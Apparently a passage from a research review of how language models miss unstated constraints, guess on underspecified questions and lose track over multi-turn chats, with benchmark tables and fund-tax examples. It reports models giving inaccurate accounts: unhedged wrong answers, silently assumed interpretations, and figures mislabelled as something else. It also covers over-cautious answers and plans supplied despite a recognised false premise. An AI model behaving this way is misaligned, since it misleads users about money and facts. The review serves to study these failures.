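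| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of the ten models on an ordinary test, which measures only pA, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters. All ten models were over-cautious more often than they missed a constraint. GPT-5.4 made both errors. When a constraint was active, it answered fewer than half of the presence questions correctly but got every other kind of question right.

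Over-caution can do harm too. In a hypothetical case, a model with a habit of recommending certified copies might send someone to pay a notary when a photocopy would do. Selectivity gives equal weight to missed constraints and unnecessary precautions, which may not suit every use. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. DeepSeek R1 has a higher selectivity (0.84) than Claude Opus 4.6 because it is less often over-cautious, but it misses about 4% of constraints and Claude misses none. If constraints are present in half of all cases, Claude is the better choice when a missed constraint does at least nearly twice as much harm as an unnecessary precaution.

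CORE-100 also has some bearing on whether the car wash question is unclear. HOB's standard car wash scenario, in which the user needs a clean car for a road trip, is on the list of candidates that failed human validation even after a rewrite. The list doesn't give the exact reason, and the fault may have been in the gift card version. But models show the same weakness on the scenarios that passed, so the weakness doesn't depend on one badly worded puzzle.

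Selectivity describes only a model's answers, so Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the processing inside two smaller open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether the constraint applied, and it was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied each model's internal state from a run where the question stated the constraint into a run where the question left it unstated. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but barely affected GPT-OSS-20B. Evidently, a model can contain information about a constraint that has little influence on its answer. However, the classifier's accuracy may be inflated because the scenarios came from HOB. If the two versions of each scenario differed in length as much as HOB's rewrites, by ten words on average, the classifier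 could have detected length instead of the constraint.

### What happened to the prompting fixes

In Jo's experiment, changing the instructions seemed to fix the error. Jo tested six sets of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times with the car wash 100 metres away. The model was never right when it had no instructions or was told only to act as an expert adviser. Adding the user's profile to that role produced 6 correct answers. Adding the STAR template instead, which makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, produced 17. The role, template and profile together produced 19, and adding further background about the user's circumstances produced 20.

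The task line appears to account for most of the template's effect. In all 17 successes with the template and the role alone, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must go, that text influences every word that follows. The template prompts the model to state the purpose of the trip before making a recommendation, without supplying any new facts.

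The short template worked much less well inside a longer, more realistic prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in 100 of 100 runs with the short template. Jo then put the same template inside the instructions for InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. These instructions were more than 60 lines long and included requirements to keep answers short and lead with specifics. With them, Claude was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

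Jo argues that the longer instructions made the model answer before it reasoned. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. This reply fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of answering first from the other changes, such as the length of the instructions and the interview role. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score with the template may be partly due to the newer model.

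Neither of Jo's studies included a gift card version, so they cannot show whether the template made Claude take account of the errand or just made driving a more likely answer. Li and colleagues tested three other prompts in a way that can tell these apart. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. They registered the 12 comparisons in advance, which prevented them from picking out favourable results afterwards. Only one comparison showed a reliable gain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04.

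Listing conditions raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 66% to 75%. But on CORE-100, the same instruction left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint applied, even though the model was still missing more than half of the presence questions. It also made GPT-5.4 more cautious when the constraint didn't apply, so selectivity fell by 0.04. A fourth instruction, which Li and colleagues kept out of the 12 comparisons, told models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely by making the model over-cautious.

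The format of CORE-100 may have made these prompts less effective, because it requires the answer on the first line. Jo blames this answer-first order for the failures in InterviewMate. A model that reasons privately before replying can still benefit from an instruction to list conditions, but a model that doesn't must choose an answer before listing any. The results are therefore better evidence against short prompts in a multiple-choice test than against reasoning in general.

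Hay suggests that the models that fail the car wash question are mostly small or have their "thinking" mode turned off. Opper's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

### Impossible tasks and newer models

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "salience bias" for the pull of prominent but irrelevant details. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests, each based on a false premise. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at no more than 8 kilograms a load, and what the work will cost. The sand would run out of the funnel. A model succeeds only if it identifies the problem and declines to produce the plan.

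The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5%, and eight of the models were below 30%. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. For 44% of the requests, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem early but still supplied the plan. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, without the numbers and the planning task. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. As with the car wash question, the models mostly had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

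These scores are much lower than those on CORE-100. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint on CORE-100 but succeeded on only 44.5% of SaliTrap. One reason is that CORE-100 always offers a workable option, whereas SaliTrap requires the model to reject the request. Another is that, while building SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had misled strong models. The results show that those models have the weakness, but not how often ordinary users would run into it.

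Prompting looked more effective in this study. Telling the models to first check whether the available tools and conditions allowed the task raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that rejected every request for a plausible reason could get a perfect score. Researchers would need to add matching tasks that can be done, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, to find out whether the instruction improves judgement or only encourages refusals.

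The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in these tests are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and both companies have since released newer ones. Testing those on the original question would reveal little, because Danilevsky says that models have since learned the example from the web, and a model that has memorised "drive" will pass without having improved at anything else. Less famous versions of the question are more informative. One that Li and colleagues put to ten models in July 2026 was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving 46% of the time.

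## Removing the subject of a question: models ask or guess

The car wash question implies every fact that a model needs. Sadi and colleagues tested what models do when a fact is missing by removing the subject from each of 142 factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same. The best reply to the stripped version is to ask which chief the user means.

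### The same question with and without its subject

Underspecified questions may be harder for other reasons, so a high error rate on them doesn't prove that the missing fact caused the errors. Sadi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving five open models two versions of the same question and comparing the results. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis before scoring the replies.

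The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions. With the subject removed, they asked for it (or occasionally declined to answer) on 33.7% of the questions and answered the rest. Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

| Model | Asked or declined, stripped questions | Selective risk, complete questions | Selective risk, stripped questions | Wrong answers with no hedge |
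|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The models asked at almost the same rate, although they come from four different developers. The effect on errors varied much more, from 18 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 3 points for Nemotron.

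When the subject was missing, wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, from 38.5% to 34.5%. Correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, and requests for the missing subject replaced these answers. The higher selective risk therefore applies to users who get an answer, which is less likely to be correct than an answer to a complete question.

In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It was right only with the subject in 97 of these cases and only without it in 20, so the result above cannot be due only to models asking for clarification on the easy questions and answering the hard ones.

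With the subject removed, the models still matched the expected answer in 48% of their attempts. Some of the stripped questions contained strong clues, and all of them came from public tests that may have been in the models' training data. The average therefore combines questions that had lost little with others that had become impossible to answer properly.

The 33.7% figure depends almost entirely on a correction that the researchers made after scoring. Their rules counted a request for the missing subject as an abstention, but both raters had marked such replies as answers, usually wrong ones. The researchers reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and relabelled 247, including 238 replies to stripped questions. Only one of the 239 abstentions on stripped questions, an empty reply, was in the original labels. Without the correction, the models would have appeared never to ask,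 and their selective risk on stripped questions could have been as high as 68%. The raters had agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored, but a high agreement rate doesn't rule out a mistake that both raters make. Sadi and colleagues published the original labels so that others can check the changes.

Another flaw is that 14 of the questions refer to answer options that the models never saw ("Which of the following..."), so even the complete versions were unanswerable. Leaving these questions out lowers both error rates but not the difference between them. Without them, selective risk rises from 34.1% on complete questions to 48.8% when the subject is removed.

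The models also did worse on specialist questions, with a selective risk of 57.4% against 34.0% for general ones. The gap was at least 21 points in every model. But the two groups came largely from different tests, and more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to trigger popular misconceptions. The gap may have more to do with those tests than with specialist knowledge.

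### Guesses that read like ordinary answers

A user who receives a guess about the wrong chief can spot the mistake if the reply says which chief the model assumed. The models named the subject they had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 (5.7%) of their 471 attempts to answer stripped questions. The researchers found these replies by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed some.

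Hedges were not much more useful as a warning. Sadi and colleagues checked whether models expressed doubt without being prompted to, and found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", and most of the other unhedged answers were plain statements. The researchers did not count mild qualifiers such as "likely" as hedges, so a broader definition would have found more signs of doubt.

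The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%). Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. A hedge is thus a reason to check an answer, but many answers without one were also wrong, and a user who ignored every hedged answer would avoid only about a quarter of the wrong ones. Wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

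Removing a question's subject barely changed how often the models hedged their wrong answers. They hedged 27.3% of them without the subject and 22.3% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The test conditions may have discouraged both asking and hedging. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and a short answer has less room for caveats. They ran three of the models at their lowest reasoning setting and turned reasoning off in the two Gemma models. They tested no proprietary models, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

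### Calling a question ambiguous without asking about it

Models may guess because they don't notice that a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this by asking ten models to answer 1,000 questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Su and Cardie use "ambiguous" broadly, to include questions with a missing year or country, such as "Who was the president?"

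The first two columns of figures below show how often each model called a question ambiguous when asked to judge it. The last two show how often it asked a clarifying question when given an ambiguous one to answer, with or without Wikipedia passages retrieved for that question.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked, without passages | Asked, with passages |
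|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
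| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

These are all older models. The paper mostly calls the Claude models 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, but one table lists them as version 4.5, so it is unclear which versions produced these figures.

Eight of the ten models called at least 60% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, yet none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. There is strong evidence that the models rarely ask, but weaker evidence that they recognise ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous almost equally often. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet were the best at telling them apart, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. GPT-4o judged 65% of questions ambiguous even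 after annotators had rewritten them to have a single meaning. Asking models whether a question is ambiguous may simply make them more likely to say yes.

Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct. Huang and colleagues decided against using the same collection as a main source of labelled questions, partly because its annotators were inconsistent about what counts as unclear.

The few clarifying questions the models asked were also poorly targeted. Claude Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more often than on the ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet was the only model that asked noticeably more often when the question was ambiguous (2.3%, against 0.2% for clear questions).

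These rates are far below the 33.7% in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. The models were different, and Su and Cardie told theirs to answer directly, but the questions probably matter too. "Of which tribe was this chief?" refers to someone the user hasn't mentioned, so the wording shows that something is missing. "How long do I have to appeal?" looks complete. So does "Who played Annie?", one of Su and Cardie's examples, although different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

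Retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But they also reduced the already small number of clarifying questions. Claude Haiku asked for clarification on 28 of the 575 ambiguous questions without passages and 14 with them, while Claude Sonnet went from 13 to 2. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from the two Claude models and Qwen2.5-14B, because most of the other models asked too rarely without passages for their rates to fall much.

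Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. If a search for "Who played Annie?" returned only an article about the 1982 film, the model would have a well-supported answer and no reminder of the other films. This is a concern for chatbots that search the web, because a source can make an answer look more trustworthy without showing that it fits the user's situation.

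### Whether the fault lies with the question

A model may lose marks for a reasonable answer if a test question is underspecified. Huang and colleagues examined four tests and found that the share of underspecified questions ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts.

One of the questions was "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The expected answer was Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The question doesn't give a year or define "richest", and "the championship" could refer to the Championship, English football's second division. Leicester has played there in recent years and Manchester City hasn't, so GPT-4o's answer may have been better.

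The effect of rewriting the underspecified questions varied between tests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100% by how closely its words matched the expected ones. On questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches, GPT-4o's score rose from 37% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 50%. On FRAMES, they gained 17 and 9 points respectively. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o gained 8 points and Gemini lost 2, probably because quiz questions already contain most of the necessary detail.

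Huang and colleagues treat these gains as an upper limit, because the models that rewrote the questions could see the expected answers. They checked that the rewrites rarely contained words from those answers, but a rewrite can still make a question easier, for example by adding a clue.

The shares of underspecified questions are also rough, because the language model that identified them was right on only 71% of one set of labelled questions and 77% of another. It seems to have confused missing context with other problems. It flagged a FRAMES question about the vaccine for the disease that killed a composer's father, on the grounds that accounts of his death differ. That makes the question difficult, but the question leaves nothing out. It also flagged a question asking who wrote "The Wedding March" (or "Here Comes the Bride"). Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner the second, so the question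 rests on the false premise that they are the same piece. Gemini answered Wagner and was marked wrong because the test's reference answer was Mendelssohn.

A low score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. It is also poor evidence that the model wouldn't ask for the missing subject, because the researchers told it to answer with a short list, which left no room for a question. The people who write and mark the tests are responsible for both problems, and tests that give no credit for asking may also encourage developers to train models to guess.

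The model is still partly at fault. GPT-4o scored 57% on Natural Questions even after the questions were rewritten, and the models tested by Sadi and colleagues got 39% of their answers wrong when the question was complete. Outside a benchmark, a user who asks about the richest club needs to know which division and year the answer applies to, even if Leicester City is a defensible answer.

### When the missing facts arrive later

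In an ordinary chat, the user can supply a missing fact in a later message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use facts supplied this way. The researchers took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including maths problems, programming and database queries, and split each one into pieces.

One maths problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message in the split version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting. A model that calculates as soon as it has the rate and the target will answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

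Another language model played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message and could answer a clarifying question with the relevant piece. Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 92 to 71 out of 100 on maths and from 93 to 46 on database queries. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

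The decline was mostly in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). The score for good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A model that solves a problem in one conversation may therefore fail in another where the user provides the same facts.

Early assumptions seem to be part of the cause. On the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that early attempts cause failure, since models might answer early on problems they would get wrong anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a version in which the user repeated all the pieces at the end. GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, but it scored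 91 when given the same list in a new conversation. It had every fact in one message in both cases, so something in the earlier exchange must have lowered its score.

Laban and colleagues also found that models' answers to several tasks grew longer with each attempt, which suggests that the models were patching old answers instead of starting again. Warning the models that the instructions might be incomplete and arrive over several messages improved scores by only about 1%. The researchers advise users to put everything they have said into one message and send it in a new conversation.

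The drop doesn't occur in every long task. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it came two sentences at a time as when it came all at once. They could translate each new sentence without changing the earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

The simulated users always supplied every necessary fact by the end. Laban and colleagues think models would do even worse with real people, who may give up or never mention the missing fact. But real users might also notice a mistaken assumption and correct it, which the simulated users rarely did.

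### Newer models and the effect of earlier replies

*Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study won one of two top awards at a major machine-learning conference. The award committee discussed concerns about its dated models but judged that its conclusions remained relevant. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with five models, two of them much newer, and its results support that judgement. Splitting the instructions lowered the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B.

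The newer models lost less, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. GPT-4o is the only model in both studies, and its average drop in the original was 28 points. The new study used a somewhat different set of problems, reduced the randomness in the models' replies, and scored only the final answer, whereas the original credited the best attempt.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a drop of at least 31% on maths problems, though special training removed most of it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieving documents improved answers but didn't eliminate the drop.

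The length of a conversation is probably not the main cause. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small open models yes-or-no questions after up to 20 earlier user messages. More messages often left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The clearest harm occurred in Qwen2.5-7B when the earlier messages pushed it towards the wrong answer. As these messages accumulated, both its accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" answers fell.

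To measure how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged." They kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. If early assumptions caused most of the drop in performance, deleting them should have reversed most of it. The average gain was only 2.7 points, compared with an average drop of about 19.

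That average combines large effects in both directions. Deleting the earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks where the model had to write commands for other software, but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work. On tasks graded pass or fail, 51% of failures became successes after the deletion, and 15% of successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because models can give a different answer when they run again.

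Li and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen3-14B on 40 conversations, comparing versions with edited replies to unchanged reruns. Replacing a single earlier reply raised the score by an average of 8 points more than an unchanged rerun did. Across all five models, replies close to the final message mattered no more than earlier ones, so deleting only the most recent reply would not reliably fix the problem.

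## Fund returns and tax: a true figure that answers a different question

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) calculated five correct answers to the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" from the Indian fund's published prices. Every Indian mutual fund comes in two plans that hold the same investments. Investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor, while the Regular plan has higher fees that include a distributor's commission. Within each plan, the Growth option keeps all gains in the fund, and the payout option pays some money out to investors. Investors can also put in a lump sum or a fixed amount every month.

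| Plan and option | How the money went in | Period | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, Growth | Lump sum | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct, Growth | Lump sum | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular, payouts | Lump sum | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct, Growth | Rs 5,000 a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct, Growth | Lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% |

The difference between 13.97% and 14.72% comes from fees, and is worth about Rs 29,300 on Rs 1 million invested for three years. The payout option has the highest three-year return, but its investors received a total of about Rs 144 for every Rs 100 invested, compared with Rs 148 from the Growth option. The percentage measures the return on money while it is in the fund, and payouts leave less money there to grow.

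Yadav and colleagues use the term "frame collapse" for cases where a model commits to one interpretation of an underspecified question without establishing that it is the right one or telling the user. For example, someone who holds the Regular plan might get the reply "14.72%", which is the correct figure for a plan they don't own. A common safeguard is to check that an answer agrees with its source. This answer would pass because 14.72% is in the fund's records, but the check doesn't cover whether the figure fits the user's situation.

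The researchers expect a model to use what it knows about the investor. Failing that, it should say which basis it has used and name the important alternatives. If the plan is unknown, for example, it should give both returns with labels. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer. This standard is looser than the one for the question about the unnamed chiefs, where the best reply was to ask, but a fund has only two plans and a single sentence can cover both.

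### One figure with an unclear name

Sometimes the ambiguity is in the data. Yadav and colleagues put 22 financial questions, each in three wordings, to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, and supplied the output of a lookup tool. In one condition, the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label. In another, it returned a single figure whose name did not make clear exactly what it measured. For 14 of the questions, that single figure was not the one the user had asked for. On those questions, the models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when given the single figure, compared with 7 out of 126 when given the labelled figures.

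One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned 84,955 under the name "growth". This was a month's change in the funds' total assets, which also reflects movements in share prices. GPT-4.1 replied that the net inflow was Rs 84,955 crore (about Rs 850 billion), which was 2.9 times the actual figure of about Rs 293 billion.

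The researchers call this a mislabel, because the model attached the user's term to a figure that measures something else. They counted 44 mislabels among the 96 wrong answers. The other 52 were silent readings, which are true under another interpretation of the question but don't mention that interpretation. Even when the question was precise, 26 of 42 answers were mislabels. In those cases, the model should have replied that the data didn't contain the figure.

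Another question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2%. The tool supplied an index return of 7.6%, which excluded dividends, and all nine answers were yes. Since 2018, the Indian regulator has required such comparisons to include dividends, which raise the index's return to 8.9%, more than the funds returned.

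The mistakes were partly understandable, because the prompt told the models to use any data provided and it is reasonable to assume that a lookup tool returns what the user wanted. But removing that instruction didn't reduce mislabels, and rewriting the questions to name the required figure barely changed the number of wrong answers across all the data conditions (131 and 130 out of 558).

Clearer field names helped only in some cases. In three small open models, mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 where the new names showed that the figure belonged to a different company, fund, plan or method. Where the figure was closely related to the one requested, mislabels barely changed (59 and 57 out of 72). Even when the field name identified the figure as a change in assets, all nine answers from these models gave it as the net inflow.

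The scoring was strict in that an answer that correctly described its figure still counted as wrong if it didn't mention the alternative. However, a finance-trained reviewer independently marked 50 of the answers and agreed closely with the original scores.

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99 of 126 answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in only 38, and it usually pointed out the problem or asked a question.

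### Two labelled figures, and which comes first

Many current models handle the choice well when they are given the alternatives. Yadav and colleagues gave 11 models real price records for ten funds and left open either the plan or whether the investor had paid in a lump sum or monthly. They scored only the answers that two AI systems interpreted the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the open choice in all of their scored answers. Together, the 11 models made the choice without saying so in 149 of 713 answers, and five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, gave 140 of those 149.

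In all 81 cases where models assumed how the user had invested the money without saying so, they assumed a lump sum. The user had written "I have been investing" since 2021, which suggests regular payments.

When the question didn't specify a plan, most answers gave both returns, but the order depended on how the data was laid out. In 130 of 145 answers that showed both plans, the model started with the plan in the first column. Swapping the columns changed the leading plan in 61 of 84 matched pairs. Yadav and colleagues consider this a less serious problem than frame collapse because the user can see both figures with their labels, but they didn't test whether readers rely on the first figure. Grok 4.7 called Regular "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that listed it first and in none that listed it second, although the order had no such meaning.

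### Missing facts about the investor

Tax depends on facts about the investor that a question about a fund may never mention. In one test case, an Indian who lives abroad is selling a holding in a debt fund that cost Rs 500,000 and has gained Rs 52,835. The law requires 30% of a non-resident's gain to go to tax before the money reaches the bank, plus a levy of 4% on that tax:

52,835 × 0.30 × 1.04 ≈ 16,484

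The investor receives Rs 536,350, but a model that assumes they live in India will promise Rs 552,835.

In the other case, an Indian resident is selling an equity fund with a gain of Rs 266,118. The annual tax-free allowance is Rs 125,000, and gains on other shares have already used up Rs 60,000 of it. That leaves Rs 65,000:

(266,118 − 65,000) × 0.125 × 1.04 ≈ 26,145

A model that leaves out the earlier gains will calculate Rs 18,345. If it includes them but uses the rate and allowance that India replaced in July 2024, it will calculate Rs 23,516.

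Yadav and colleagues gave these cases to AI agents with tools for looking up the investor's profile, holdings and fund data. They focused on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both had failed in earlier runs, so the results help explain the failure but don't show how common it is. When the researchers removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residency was missing.

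Gemini 3.1 Pro often didn't look up the deciding fact when it was available. The model fetched the fact in only 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description mentioned it, but in 10 of 10 when it was a required input or an item on a checklist. If the requirement named the deciding fact, the model also answered both cases correctly every time.

Models didn't always use the facts they fetched. In another version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's non-resident status in all 15 runs, but in 14 of them it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that assumed residency. GPT-4.1 followed a checklist and fetched the deciding fact in all ten runs, but never gave a correct answer. In the non-resident case, it could state the 30% rate when asked, and it applied the rate in all ten runs when the question explicitly asked for the amount after tax.

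In the case about earlier gains, GPT-4.1 used the old tax rule because its training data ended before the change. Adding the current rule to the prompt raised its correct answers from 0 to 5 out of 5. But when a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, GPT-4.1 repeated the outdated figure in all five runs. A rule from an external source therefore helps only if someone keeps the source up to date.

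Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better. They looked up the deciding fact without being told to and answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs. With only 20 runs on two cases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave 99 wrong answers about unclear figures, so looking up a missing fact and doubting a figure supplied by a tool may be separate abilities.

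Models fall back on similar defaults when users don't name a country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on topics such as legal protection against discrimination. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, they more often compared countries or answered in general terms. Asking for a single answer can therefore hide differences between countries that a model would otherwise have mentioned.

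Models are better at detecting a missing fact when the text makes the gap obvious. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) removed a necessary figure from US tax cases, for example by replacing a salary with the statement that Alice "had income". The models could return "null" instead of an amount, and the four that were most accurate on complete cases generally did. Those four gave the original answer less than 2% of the time. A question about selling a fund has no such obvious gap, so the model has to identify residency as relevant on its own.

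The same four models handled contradictions badly. When a case said both that a couple filed jointly and that they filed separately, the models usually calculated a tax bill anyway. On such cases they returned the original answer 63–76% of the time. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked them in a separate call to check the facts instead of solving the case, the models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. Blocking an answer whenever this check found a conflict lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

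### Judges and tests that accept the wrong reading

Developers often use a second model to judge a chatbot's answers. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers based on a single unclear figure, including the 96 wrong answers and 61 acceptable ones. In some versions, the judge also saw the data or a data dictionary, which described what each field measured. The researchers ran the test both with and without telling the judge what the user had meant, since a judge in a real product wouldn't know this.

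| What the judge had | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers accepted (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |
| Data and the user's meaning | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Data, dictionary and the user's meaning | 40 | 0 | 23 |

The judge that had the dictionary but didn't know the user's meaning rejected every mislabel but accepted 42 of the 52 silent readings. This is partly because its instructions asked whether each reply answered the question. A lump-sum return does answer a vague question about returns, but the user can't tell which version of the question it answers. The researchers suggest requiring every answer to state its interpretation, but they did not test this with a judge. The judge using the dictionary also rejected 28% of acceptable answers, and someone has to write an accurate description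 of every field for it.

Tests with a single reference answer have a similar weakness, because the score can depend on which defensible answer is used as the reference. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company filings, each with two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. The researchers labelled one answer to each question as the "default" and the other as the one the user intended. The same GPT-4o answers scored 37.0% when graded against the default and 12.1% when graded against the intended answer.

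The researchers' default is not always the natural reading of the question. For Meta's operating income, they chose the app segment, although someone who asks about it probably means the whole company. Five annotators who saw only the questions and source passages chose the default 66% of the time.

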